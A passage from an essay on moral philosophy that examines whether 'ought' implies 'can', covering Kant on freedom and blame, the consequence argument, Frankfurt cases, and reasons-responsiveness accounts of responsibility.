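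Kant then takes up the harder case of children who turn out badly despite an education that did other children good. They show "early depravity" and get worse as they grow up, until people consider them born villains, incapable of improvement. Kant admits that blaming them seems quite unfair at first. Yet people do blame them, and the children themselves think they deserve it. He explains this by supposing that their conduct expresses evil principles they adopted voluntarily. On this view, their early and consistent wickedness makes them all the more culpable.

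This is weak evidence for a choice outside time. A child may accept a reproach because he believes what adults tell him. The comparison with other pupils shows that schooling was not the only cause of his character, but it does not rule out temperament, which Kant had listed among the causes of the malicious lie. Since Kant was a determinist about nature, he must have thought there was always some natural difference between the child who turned out well and the child who did not.

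In *Religion Within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant extended the claim to everyone. He argued that people must have made themselves morally good or evil, since otherwise nobody could hold them responsible for it. He located evil in the principles a person adopts, and he thought anyone could change them. Even someone corrupt at the root can become good by his own efforts, Kant argued, because duty commands him to be good and "duty commands nothing but what we can do". This argument implies that a wrongdoer can reform, but it doesn't explain how. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier passage about the villains, in which Kant called their evil principles "unchangeable", because it implies that they can become better if they ought to.

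### From duty to ability, or the reverse?

Stern (2004), in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’? And Did Kant Think It Does?*, contrasts Kant's reasoning with how some recent philosophers use the principle. James Griffin, for example, argues that people are naturally partial to their families and their own projects, so they cannot promote everyone's interests impartially, as utilitarianism demands. He concludes that a norm which ignores such limits is "no norm at all". Kant instead wrote that we must estimate people's moral capacity by the law, and not work out their duties from what experience tells us about their capacity.

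Stern concludes that Kant held only a weak version of "ought implies can". On this version, people have no obligation to do what they cannot do, but the act might still be right. Utilitarians could then say that perfect impartiality is right even if no human is obliged to achieve it.

Kahn, in *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, objects that if "ought" entails "can", anyone who infers that people can do something from their duty to do it must also accept the inference that people have no duty to do what they cannot do. Kant sometimes drew the second inference himself, as when he wrote that a duty to love is absurd because nobody can love at will.

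Kahn is right about the logic, but Stern has still identified a real difference over what people should be most confident about. Suppose a psychologist believes that the swindlers' daughter was unable to be honest with strangers because of her childhood, and infers that she had no duty to tell the bus driver the truth. A Kantian is sure that she had this duty and infers that she was able to fulfil it. Both accept "ought implies can", so the principle cannot settle their disagreement.

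Kant thought that duty is always a better starting point than observation for judging what someone could have chosen, because observation reveals only her empirical character. On this view, as long as she was in her senses, nothing discovered about her childhood could show that she was unable to choose honesty. This will reassure people who are already certain of the duty, but to a psychologist it will look as though Kant has made his claim impossible for evidence to refute.

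### What kind of ability?

Interpreters also disagree about what Kant meant by "can". Christine Korsgaard takes him to mean that people can be motivated to do what they know they ought to do, with no guarantee that the world will let them succeed. Markus Kohl reads "can" as also requiring a general physical capacity to perform the action. In his example, Meg has no duty to run and pull a child out of the road if her legs are broken, but she does if they are sound, and an unexpected cramp on the way does not cancel that duty.

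Kahn thinks Kant required the ability to do the particular act on the particular occasion. On this reading, the cramp ends Meg's duty to rescue the child but leaves her a duty to try. Kahn cites Kant's remark in the *Religion* that the act and its opposite must both be in the person's power at the moment of acting, and an unpublished note from the late 1770s in which Kant lists knowledge, capacity and opportunity. But that note is about the grounds for imputing an act to someone, and a person might have a duty that nobody could fairly hold her to.

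The malicious liar has no cramp. He is physically able to tell the truth, and what matters is whether he could have chosen to. On this point, Scholten defends a much weaker reading of Kant than most. He distinguishes three kinds of ability:

- A seller has the *general* ability to tell the truth if he is competent to do it.
- He also has the *specific* ability if he would succeed if he tried.
- He has the *transcendental* ability if he can do it regardless of everything that happened before.

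Scholten argues that "ought", as Kant used it, implies only that the agent has the general ability and, for all he knows, the specific ability too. He points out that in the gallows example Kant writes that the man "judges" that he can refuse. He also borrows an example from Hilary Bok, who adapted it from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man is torn between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. A determinist tells him that only one of these is a real possibility, but cannot tell him which. The young man still has the same decision to make. If his mother were in England and he could reach her only by swimming the Channel, he would have nothing to decide, because he would not believe he would get there if he tried. So a person who is deciding what to do needs to believe that he would succeed if he tried, and he can believe this even if determinism is true. He does not need to believe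 that he can act independently of the past.

This fits the gallows example well, since the man is thinking about a choice he might face. It fits the malicious lie less well, because the people who blame the liar already know what he did and much of why, and Kant claims that reason could have determined him to act otherwise regardless of those causes. Kant also wrote that without transcendental freedom there can be no moral law and no imputation. Scholten grants that this may have been Kant's considered view, and argues only that "ought implies can" did not commit him to it. If Scholten is right, Kant must have had another reason for requiring spontaneity, most likely his conviction that an act is not really the agent's own if its causes go back to a time before she existed.

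### What can teaching do to a choice outside time?

Kant gave his mother much of the credit for his character. The memoir printed with the English translation of the *Critique of Practical Reason* quotes him saying that she "planted and fostered the first germ of good in me". It is hard to see how she could have done this if he chose his own character outside time. Either her teaching affected that choice, in which case something earlier helped to determine it, or it did not, and she seems to have changed only his outward behaviour.

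A Kantian can reply that teaching, like any other natural cause, changes a child's empirical character, but that the child's whole life, including how he responds to his teachers, is still the appearance of what he is in himself. Yet if the past and the laws of nature together fix the malicious lie, the liar could have chosen differently only if the past or the laws would have been different too. Scholten notes that interpreters have defended both options. If the past would have been different, the swindlers' daughter's choice bears on events before her birth, perhaps including her parents' frauds. A Kantian then needs to explain why she is to blame for her own lies and not for theirs.

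Kant gives moral education a limited task. Towards the end of the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he suggests telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man who refuses to join in slandering an innocent person, even when powerful people offer him bribes and then threaten him. The boy's admiration grows as the man stands to lose more by staying honest. The teacher helps the boy see clearly a standard he can already recognise. In the *Religion*, Kant distinguishes the gradual reform of someone's habits from a "revolution" in their basic principles. Teachers can help with habits, but people have to bring about the revolution themselves.

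This does not explain why well-taught children should turn out better on the whole, if their basic choice does not depend on teaching. Kant could answer that we do not know that they do. He held that nobody can ever be certain that a person acted from duty rather than self-interest, so well-taught children may just be better behaved. The answer is consistent, but it implies that Kant could not know whether his mother had done him any moral good.

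Kant raised a similar problem about God. If God created human beings, God seems to be the source of their actions, and they would be like the mechanical figures of the French inventor Vaucanson, wound up by a "Supreme Artist". Kant replied that God creates people as they are in themselves and does not cause their actions in time. But this seems only to move the problem to what a person is in herself, her "intelligible character", which has to be her own doing. Kant admitted that his solution was hard to explain and asked whether anyone had an easier one.

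Pereboom asks whether anyone can seriously believe Kant's account. Kant claimed to have shown only that spontaneity does not conflict with natural causation, and said that he had not tried to prove that spontaneity is possible. Pereboom points out that a claim can be free of contradiction and still be incredible, such as the claim that aliens will enslave humanity within a year. If the person in herself is identical to the person we observe, then the same being both is and is not causally determined to lie. If they are distinct, then every free choice happens to match what natural causes would have produced. A single match would be unremarkable, but over many choices we would expect some to depart from the laws of nature. Pereboom accepts that some people may find it credible that God created only people whose free choices would fit those laws, but others will reject the theology or the idealism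 this requires.

### Freedom as a practical standpoint

Many Kantians put less weight on the metaphysics. They start from Kant's remark in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we cannot act except "under the idea of freedom". Someone deciding whether to lie cannot wait to find out what her upbringing will make her do. She has to decide, and in doing so she treats the decision as hers. A psychologist might explain the decision afterwards, but explaining it is a different task from making it and does not show that she was wrong to deliberate. Moral education is also less puzzling on this reading, because a lesson that an observer sees as one cause of the pupil's later conduct also offers the pupil reasons that she can accept or reject. Pereboom interprets Kant similarly, as holding that people are entitled to presuppose their freedom when they make moral judgements, although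 they have no theoretical knowledge of it.

It is less clear that this can justify blame. When the bus driver considers whether the swindlers' daughter deserves to suffer, he is not deciding how to act in her place. Kant thought that an island society should execute its last murderer before disbanding, even though no good would come of it. Pereboom imagines the murderer protesting that natural causes determined what he did. The islanders would have to answer that they have no evidence that he is free, but that their belief in his freedom is consistent and they need it to punish people like him. Pereboom reasonably thinks that harming someone requires far more justification than this.

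Pereboom also thinks that duty gives people less reason to believe in spontaneity than Kant supposed. Telling someone that she ought not to steal can guide her as long as she does not yet know what she will do, and stealing may be wrong even if she could not have refrained. But Pereboom agrees with Kant that nobody could deserve blame in the basic sense without spontaneity, and he finds the general outline of Kant's position attractive. If Pereboom is right, the bus driver can still tell the swindlers' daughter that she wronged him and ask her to stop lying, but Kant's argument does not entitle him to make her suffer simply because she deserves it.

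## Does determinism remove both duty and blame?

Kant kept duty and blame by crediting people with a power that no earlier event determines. For anyone who doubts that people have this power, "ought implies can" becomes a threat to blame. Suppose that the past and the laws of nature together fixed the lie that the swindlers' daughter told the bus driver. One can then argue as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an act only if it was wrong of her to do it.
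2. It was wrong of her only if she ought to have refrained.
3. She ought to have refrained only if she could have refrained.
4. So she deserves blame only if she could have refrained.
5. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have refrained from what she did.
6. So if determinism is true, nobody ever deserves blame.

The fourth line is the alternative possibilities principle as it applies to blame. In its general form, the principle is that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides in the debate about determinism usually took the general principle for granted until about fifty years ago. David Widerker derived the version about blame from "ought implies can" in 1991. Copp (1997), in *Defending the principle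 of alternate possibilities*, argued that anyone who rejects this version must also reject "ought implies can" or some other seemingly innocent assumption.

Some people doubt the principle that we are blameworthy only for what we could have avoided. Saying that it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid is unlikely to persuade them, since that is roughly what they doubt. Widerker and Copp derive the principle from a claim about duty, that "ought" implies "can", so their argument might persuade them. The derivation also leaves little room for tracing blame back to an earlier choice. We may blame a drunk driver for failing to brake in time, even though he could not, because he chose to drink. But if determinism is true, he could not have refrained from drinking either.

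### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen used his consequence argument to defend the claim about determinism in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Nobody has a choice about what happened before there were people, or about the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the lie follows logically from that past and those laws, so nobody has a choice about the lie either.

In the formal version, N*p* means that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. Let H be a full description of the world at some time before there were people, L the laws of nature, and A the truth that the seller lied. Van Inwagen uses two rules. One is that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. The other is that from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), we may infer N*q*. The argument then runs:

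- If determinism is true, then necessarily, if H and L are true, so is A. It follows that H → (L → A) is a necessary truth, which gives N(H → (L → A)).
- Nobody has a choice about the remote past, so NH. This gives N(L → A).
- Nobody has a choice about the laws, so NL. This gives NA.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that the inference to N*q* can fail. Suppose a woman could have tossed a coin but left it in her pocket. She had no choice about its not landing heads, because she could not have made it land heads. Likewise, she had no choice about its not landing tails. Van Inwagen's rules imply that she had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But she did, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and revised his definition of having no choice. One such revision says that people have a choice about a truth if something they could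 have done *might* have made it false. On that definition, the woman had a choice about the coin's not landing heads, so the counterexample no longer works.

David Lewis's 1981 objection is harder to avoid. Perhaps the seller was able to tell the truth, even though the past or the laws of nature would have had to be slightly different if she had. She would not have had to cause that difference, so this is not the incredible ability to change the past or break a law of nature. Whether Lewis is right depends on what we mean by saying that she could have told the truth.

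### Could the seller have told the truth?

In *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness*, Haji (2021) distinguishes a strong "can" from a weak one. In the strong sense, the seller could have told the truth only if she might have done so given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Determinism rules this out. In the weak sense, we may vary some facts about the past or the laws when judging whether she could have told the truth.

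People often seem to use the weak sense. In a review of Haji's *Obligation and Responsibility*, Pereboom (2024) describes Mario, a native Italian speaker who orders in English at an Italian restaurant in New York. The menu is in both languages and the waiter speaks Italian. "You could have ordered in Italian!" seems true, and we would not expect to withdraw it if we learned that determinism is true.

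The best-known weak account is conditional. It holds that the seller could have told the truth if she would have told it had she wanted to. Phobias are a problem for this account. Elzein, in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, mentions a woman who would reliably succeed in buying a pet snake if she tried, but whose phobia makes her psychologically unable to buy one. Similarly, we would not say that someone could save a drowning child if a phobia kept her from entering the water, even if she would reach him once she chose to go in. The conditional account implies that both women can act, because it ignores whether they can want or choose to. So we can't conclude that the swindlers' daughter could have been honest just because she would have been honest had she wanted to be.

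Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara have proposed dispositional accounts, which treat abilities rather like fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile when it survives a fall, and determinism does not make it less so. Likewise, the seller may have the capacity to respond to reasons for honesty even on an afternoon when she does not use it. We test for it by asking what she would do in a range of similar situations, such as with a poorer customer or one who sounded like her grandmother. These accounts handle the phobia case better, since the woman on the bank would presumably stay out of the water however many children were drowning.

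But people can have an ability in general that they cannot use on a particular occasion. Copp, a compatibilist, discusses Julian, a footballer who drops passes in a deterministic world. According to Armil's prize-winning undergraduate essay on Copp's views, Copp thinks Julian could not have caught a ball that landed far behind him, but could have caught one that bounced off his stiff hands. Armil objects that Julian may have been able to catch footballs in general but not that one, given how stiff his hands were.

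Haji raises a similar worry. Abilities range from very general to very specific, and he asks what keeps the weak "can" from meaning only a general ability, which is not enough for duty. A man who is too drunk to drive still has the general ability to drive, but he has no duty to pick up his friend from the airport. Pereboom replies that we can use examples like this to work out how specific the ability must be before we decide whether "can" is weak or strong. Mario's ability was fairly specific, since he knew the language and had a menu and a waiter.

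In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), Christian List proposes that we judge what people can do from a psychological description of them and their situation, not a physical one. Many different arrangements of particles in the seller's brain would fit the same psychological description. Even if each arrangement has only one possible future, some may lead to a lie and others to the truth. Both are then possible for her as an agent, although only one is physically possible given the actual arrangement. An incompatibilist will reply that her brain was in one particular arrangement, and that describing it less precisely gives her no more control. List answers that abilities belong to psychology and that looking for them among particles is a mistake. But even on his view, she would have no alternative if her psychological state and circumstances alone determined what she did.

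Compatibilists can therefore point to real differences between Mario and the woman with the phobia that would remain even if determinism were true. But Mario's case is mainly evidence of how people use "could have". An incompatibilist can agree about the usage and still doubt that a seller deserves to suffer for a lie she would have avoided only if the laws of nature or events before her birth had been different. Robert Kane wrote in 1996 that the two sides had reached an impasse over which sense of "can" is relevant, and neither has found an argument that persuades the other.

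### Blame without an alternative

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) tried to avoid the impasse by arguing that responsibility does not require an ability to do otherwise, however that ability is defined. He imagines that Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide on anything else, Black will force the decision he wants, by threats, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Black can predict the decision because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

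In Haji's version, Jones steals some pears. He could not have avoided stealing them, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt's explanation is that Black's presence made no difference to what Jones did or why. When we excuse people who say they had no alternative, we assume that this is why they acted. Frankfurt therefore proposed that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

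One common reply, set out in the lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, is that Jones still had a small alternative, because he could have produced the sign that would make Black step in. But if the sign is an involuntary twitch, it is hard to see how the ability to twitch could make him responsible for theft. Widerker and others instead ask how Black can be sure what the twitch means. If it guarantees the decision, the example assumes a deterministic process, and an incompatibilist need not agree that Jones is to blame. If it doesn't, Jones might still decide the other way at the last moment. Frankfurt answered that any plausible view allows some causal connection between the early and late stages of a decision, and that the early stage need not have a deterministic cause.

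If Jones is to blame, that casts doubt on "ought implies can". According to the argument at the start, blame requires wrongdoing, so Jones ought not to have stolen the pears. "Ought implies can" then entails that he could have refrained, but Black had made sure he couldn't. Anyone who blames Jones must therefore give up one of the first three premises.

John Martin Fischer rejects "ought implies can". As a semicompatibilist, he thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism even if the ability to do otherwise is not. Fischer agrees with Copp that it can be unfair to blame people for omissions they could not help, but he thinks the simplest omissions are different. In his example, Stanley stays completely still, and someone is ready to paralyse him if he shows any inclination to move. Fischer thinks we can fairly blame Stanley for not moving, although he could not have moved. Levy (2005),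 in *Why it is Sometimes Fair to Blame Agents for Unavoidable Actions*, also uses Frankfurt's argument to reject "ought implies can".

Copp also argues that duties must guide choice. Fischer replies that a requirement guides people's choice among the options that, for all they know, are open. Stanley does not know about the threat of paralysis, so being told to move would still guide him.

Armil answers the example about Stanley by adding a drowning child and a second Stanley. The first Stanley sits there without thinking of the child. The second is inclined to get up and help, but the device then paralyses him. Neither could have saved the child, and Armil thinks neither is to blame for failing to. But Armil thinks the first is to blame for not even beginning to consider it, which he could have done. This seems right, and something similar may be true of Jones. Frankfurt himself says it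 was in a way up to Jones whether he acted on his own or because of Black. Perhaps Jones is to blame for stealing the pears of his own accord, which he could have avoided, even if he could not have avoided stealing them. If so, the Jones example threatens neither the alternative possibilities principle nor "ought implies can".

Others keep "ought implies can" and deny that blame requires wrongdoing. In *Obligation, Responsibility and Alternate Possibilities*, Zimmerman (1993) argues that blame depends on what people believe their duties are, not on what those duties actually are. Suppose a nurse who hates a patient gives him what she thinks is poison, but it is the medicine he needs. She objectively ought to have given it to him, yet she deserves blame. Jones may also deserve blame because he believed that stealing the pears was wrong, even if his inability to refrain meant that it was not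 wrong.

Haji replies that Zimmerman's account preserves blame only for people with a false belief, because if determinism rules out wrongdoing, anyone who believes she is acting wrongly is mistaken. In what Haji calls an "enlightened" deterministic world, nobody has such beliefs, so nobody deserves blame. On this account, the swindlers' daughter could become blameless by accepting a philosophical argument. That seems too easy, so defenders of blame have a reason to look for another reply.

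Even if Jones is to blame, blame may still be incompatible with determinism. Fischer made this point in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). Black never did anything, so we can ignore him when we explain the theft. If determinism is true, however, the past and the laws of nature produced the theft, so we cannot ignore them. An incompatibilist can accept everything Frankfurt says about Black and still object to blaming people for acts caused in this way.

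### Why praise may be different

The argument from "ought implies can" does not apply to praise. An honest seller might warn the bus driver about the scheme and be unable to bring herself to deceive him. If she ought to warn him, the principle requires that she be able to warn him, not that she be able to lie, and she is clearly able to warn him because she does.

Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin accept that blame requires alternatives but praise does not. In their view, responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. People who act well for good reasons are already using this ability, whereas people who act badly have it only if they could have acted better. So if determinism removes alternatives, the honest seller may still deserve praise, but nobody deserves blame.

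Elzein disagrees about praise. She says she could not saw off a healthy child's arms and therefore deserves no praise for refraining. But refraining is also the least anyone could expect of her, which may be reason enough to withhold praise. A demanding act is a better test. Suppose a man nurses a sick neighbour for ten years because, seeing how much she needs him, he cannot bring himself to leave. Most people would probably admire him more for this. They are less inclined to praise someone who gives things away compulsively, but Wolf and Nelkin can explain the difference, since that person would give even without a good reason. Their view does not address the separate complaint that people did not make their own characters, which applies to praise as much as to blame.

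### Does determinism leave any duties?

Haji argues that determinism would remove duty as well as blame. "Ought implies can" implies that if determinism is true, a seller who lied had no duty to tell the truth. But it is compatible with an honest seller having had that duty and fulfilled it. To rule this out, Haji added a premise in his earlier work, that "ought" also implies "able not to". On this premise, the honest seller had no duty to tell the truth either, because she could not have failed to tell it.

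In his 2021 paper, Haji tries to reach the same conclusion from "ought implies can" and the principle that people ought not to do something if and only if it is impermissible for them. He infers that an act is impermissible only if the agent can avoid it, and therefore that nothing is impermissible if determinism is true. He concludes that nothing is obligatory either, since failing in an obligation would be impermissible. But the inference about impermissibility covers only what people actually do. The honest seller could avoid lying, since she did avoid it, so these principles allow that lying would have been impermissible for her. To exclude this, Haji must add that an act is impermissible only for someone who is able to do it, which is the disputed premise in another form.

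Elzein's main objection to this premise is that it would free her from any duty not to saw off a child's arms. Haji replies that obligation and wrongness should require the same kind of control. But Elzein thinks "ought implies can" is plausible because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, and it is not similarly unreasonable to demand what someone cannot avoid doing. Other reasons for action work the same way. A starving woman who cannot eat may have no reason to try, but if she cannot resist eating, she still has just as good a reason to eat.

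Haji also argues from a theory on which people ought to bring about the best world they can. The sun will rise tomorrow in every world they can bring about, so the theory seems to imply that they have a duty to make it rise. Haji avoids this by limiting duties to what people can prevent. Elzein would limit them to outcomes that depend on a person's intentions. Her solution is better because it removes the absurd duty about the sunrise but keeps the obvious duty not to maim children. However, Pereboom reports in a review of Haji's *Reason's Debt to Freedom* that, although he sided against Haji, most of his class of 70 undergraduates took Haji's side.

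Without the extra premise, determinism and "ought implies can" still imply that nobody ever fails in a duty. Elzein argues that this matters little to someone deciding what to do. In one example, Ada's rich uncle is about to change his will in favour of his two small children when he has a heart attack in front of her. If she leaves without calling an ambulance, she will inherit everything. She also believes that if she doesn't call, she will turn out to have had no duty to. But like the young man in Bok's example, she doesn't yet know which option she can actually take, and she knows saving her uncle would be far better.

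Even if Ada can escape the duty just by ignoring it, anyone who cares about her uncle has the same reason to take on the duty as to fulfil it. Elzein compares Ada to Aisha, who will be ineligible to give blood for a year if she takes her holiday in sub-Saharan Africa instead of Europe. If Aisha cares about the people who need blood, she will not choose Africa to escape her duty, because they will need blood whether or not she has a duty to give it.

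This is convincing about Ada's decision, but less so about what others may say afterwards. On this view, if Ada leaves and her uncle dies, his children cannot truly say she ought to have called an ambulance. Elzein admits this seems paradoxical, and suggests that the "can" in "ought implies can" may not be the "can" that determinism threatens. The paradox gives that suggestion some support, since it is more obvious that Ada ought to have called than that both principles use "can" in the same sense.

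### Advice without desert

Pereboom accepts that determinism would rule out one kind of "ought", which is used to demand a particular act from a particular person and applies only if she can do it. He thinks another kind would survive, which is used to recommend an act as morally valuable. Someone may properly tell the swindlers' daughter that she ought to be honest with her next customer as long as the speaker cannot rule out that she will be. If she then lies, the advice was still legitimate, especially if there was good reason to think it might help motivate her.

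Pereboom wants to keep moral criticism as a form of protest, which the bus driver can make without thinking the seller deserves to suffer. Haji objects that such proposals still rely on claims about what is permissible. Pereboom would allow the state to detain dangerous offenders, as it may quarantine people with dangerous diseases. But if determinism leaves nothing obligatory, permissible or impermissible, then detention isn't permissible either. This objection depends on Haji's stronger claim, though, and so on the premise that Elzein gives good reason to reject.

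Recommendations cannot fully replace demands. When the bus driver says that the seller ought to have told him the truth, he usually means that she owed it to him, not only that it would have been better if she had. Pereboom says explicitly that the "ought" he retains does not express an obligation. On this view, the bus driver can say that the lie was bad and has a reason to protest, but he cannot say that the seller failed in a duty to him.

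### The thief and the judge

If a thief tells a judge that determinism left him no choice but to steal, the judge can reply that it leaves him no choice but to convict. Uschanov (2001) argues in *Determinism, Self-Reference and Morality* that these pleas cancel each other out, because holding someone responsible is also an act, as determined as any other. If the thief blames his appalling childhood, the judge can likewise attribute the conviction to his own comfortable one. Uschanov, himself a determinist, mentions Christmas Humphreys, a Buddhist who worked as a prosecutor and judge in Britain and believed that karma had led criminals to their crimes and him to his post.

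The judge's reply shows that the thief cannot consistently resent him for the sentence or say that the judge deserves blame for it, but it does not show that the thief deserves to go to prison. If someone hypnotised a judge into convicting an innocent woman, the judge would have an excuse, but the woman would still be innocent. Both the thief's plea and the judge's can succeed. Neither man would then deserve blame, and the sentence would still need a justification.

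Uschanov would say that being responsible means receiving the treatment people normally get for despicable acts, such as prison or the loss of their friends. But the innocent woman receives that treatment too, and she is not responsible for any crime. Determinism also does not make it pointless to argue with a judge who has not yet passed sentence. Like Ada, he does not know what he will decide and has reasons to consider. If he becomes convinced that nobody deserves to suffer, that belief may help cause a shorter sentence.

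## Can a person's character make an act impossible for them?

Even if determinism is compatible with people's ability to act otherwise, an upbringing might take that ability away from some of them. Suppose the swindlers' daughter grew up so indifferent to strangers that she could not bring herself to tell the bus driver the truth. If that means she was unable to tell him, then "ought implies can" implies that she had no duty to, and that her own dishonesty released her from it.

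The daughter had the general ability to tell the truth, since she speaks fluently, knows that no guarantee exists and is honest with her doctor. She also had the opportunity, because the bus driver had just asked her. At most, she could not bring herself to do it. Whether she could do her duty also depends on what the duty requires. Kant denied that there could be a duty to love, because nobody can love at will, and the daughter may likewise have no duty to feel concern for the bus driver. But someone who is unable to care about a listener may still be able to tell them the truth, for example out of fear of prosecution.

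### Selfish Bill

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) argues that people may be morally required to do things they cannot bring themselves to do. He accepts "ought implies can" for the sake of argument, and defines a person's abilities as what they would usually manage to do if they tried and kept trying. By this definition, nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first try, although anyone might do it by luck.

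Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road because wrapping it and putting it out is more trouble. Bill is so selfish that he cannot thoroughly will to do anything else, though he wishes he had more willpower. He has no phobia, compulsion or illness. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness releases him from the requirement to put the rubbish out. Bill is able to put it out, because he would succeed if he tried and did not give up.

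Estlund is mainly replying to people who reject demanding theories of justice because humans are too selfish to live by them. He argues that if selfishness does not release Bill from a duty, it does not release Nina or Kim, who make the same plea, even if every other human makes it too. Otherwise, if some cruelty were part of human nature, nobody would have a duty to be less cruel. The same reasoning seems to apply to a trait that comes from upbringing. However, the argument is about what people must do, and it leaves open how much blame they deserve for not doing it.

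Estlund's definition of ability has the same trouble with phobias as the conditional account of "can". It implies that the woman with the snake phobia can buy a snake, just as Bill can put out his rubbish. Estlund sets phobias, addictions and compulsions aside, and allows that some of them may cancel a requirement. But if the phobia does so and Bill's selfishness does not, his definition cannot explain why. He would probably have to say that the obstacles differ morally, since he thinks that an inability to muster the will is itself open to moral criticism, and gives the example of men who cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman.

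The political scientist David Wiens argued against Estlund that limits on people's motivation can limit what justice demands of them. In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) answered that his opponents also understand inability as failing despite trying. Wiens (2016) disputed this in *Rejoinder to Estlund*. An opponent seems free to reject that account. Someone who can never even try will not do the act either, and it is not obvious why only obstacles that come after the attempt should count.

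Bill's case also seems easy partly because it is hard to believe that he can't bring himself to do it. He would presumably find the willpower if the council fined him £500 a bag. If so, he is unwilling to make the effort for his neighbours' sake. If no fine or reward would move him, he begins to resemble the people with compulsions whom Estlund set aside.

Even if someone's character does not cancel a duty, it may affect what else she should do. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but who will never write it if he accepts. They concluded that he ought not to accept. Estlund takes no side on that conclusion, but argues that it is consistent with saying the professor ought to accept and write, just as steak with sauce may be good even if the sauce alone is not. Similarly,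 if the swindlers' daughter knows that she will lie whenever she stands to earn a commission, perhaps she has an extra duty to stop selling, although she also ought to sell honestly if she carries on.

### "I can do no other"

Character can also rule out acts that a person thinks wrong. When Martin Luther refused to recant, he reportedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, calls this kind of constraint volitional necessity. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, an article on addiction, explains that Luther cared about something so much that he could not bring himself to recant. He did not mean that recanting was logically or causally impossible, and he knew that in one sense he was quite able to do it.

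Luther was unwilling to recant and unwilling to become someone who would. An addict who fights a craving and loses feels overpowered by it, but Luther did not want to be free of what held him back. A mother who is tempted to leave her child and finds that she cannot may be like Luther, if she is glad that she cannot.

People do not usually regard it as a defect when someone's character leaves them unable to act differently. *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* observes that this inability seems to add weight to the decision. Luther said "I can do no other," but neither the admirers who give him credit for his stand nor the enemies who held it against him thought this made it any less his own.

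This makes it harder to excuse the swindlers' daughter on the ground that she could not bring herself to be honest. If she cares about money and not about customers, and has no wish to be different, then her inability also comes from what she cares about. Her lie seems to be as much her own as Luther's refusal was his. We can still treat the two differently if we hold, as Wolf and Nelkin do, that blame requires an ability to do better but praise does not require an ability to do worse. Luther needed only the ability to do what he thought right, and he had it. This gives us reason to doubt that the daughter is accountable for her lie, but not that it expresses who she is.

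### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's reasons-responsiveness theory gives a more precise way to decide which inabilities matter. It concerns the process that led to the act, which they call the "mechanism". This process must be the agent's own, which depends partly on its history. Ordinary deliberation is one such process, and an irresistible craving is another. To test how responsive a process is, we hold it fixed and ask what it would have led the agent to do if the reasons had been different. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, stresses that this does not require the agent to have had any real alternative, because the imagined situations only help to describe the process that actually operated.

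*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on autism, sets out an account of how responsive to reasons the process behind an act must be for the agent to be responsible. A process is *strongly* responsive if the agent would recognise any sufficient reason to do otherwise, choose accordingly and act on the choice. Requiring this would be too strict, because it would excuse a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong but gives in to a temptation he could have resisted. A process is *weakly* responsive if there is even one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. Requiring only this would be too lenient, because it would hold responsible a shoplifter who could stop himself only if a teenager in the café next door happened to be reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye*, which he would take as a reason not to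 steal.

Fischer and Ravizza therefore require more of people's ability to recognise reasons, which they call receptivity, than of their ability to choose and act on them, which they call reactivity. Receptivity has to follow a pattern that other people can understand. Fischer and Ravizza imagine someone interviewing the agent about a range of situations. Suppose the swindlers' daughter says that a £1,000 fine would be reason enough to tell the truth but a £10,000 fine would not. Unless she can explain this, she does not see how reasons fit together, since someone who accepts a reason as sufficient should also accept a stronger one. The pattern must also be at least minimally grounded in reality and include some moral reasons.

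Fischer and Ravizza argue that reactivity needs no pattern because it is "all of a piece". If the process would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason in even one possible situation, they conclude that the process has the power to react to any reason. This explains why the weak-willed shoplifter is responsible. He sees the reasons not to steal, and he would act on one of them if, say, the shop had a guard at the door. It also implies that the daughter had the power to stop her sales talk for the bus driver, because she broke it off for the woman who sounded like her grandmother.

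### Phobias and addictions

Alfred Mele uses the example of Fred to test the claim that someone who can react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason. Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house for ten years, and he has missed his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of fire, so he would have gone out if the house had been burning. If the claim is true, Fred could have left for the wedding, and he is responsible for staying at home.

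Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept this conclusion but deny that Fred is to blame. People can be responsible for morally neutral acts, they argue, so responsibility does not imply blame. They distinguish Fred, whose urge to stay inside is strong, from someone whose urge is literally irresistible or whose brain another person controls. They add that a fuller theory of blame could consider how drastic an incentive Fred would need to leave the house. In 2006, Fischer was open to requiring more reactivity for responsibility, with "spheres of responsiveness". Someone who would be moved only by the most extreme reasons might then not be responsible. He did not say how extreme those reasons would have to be.

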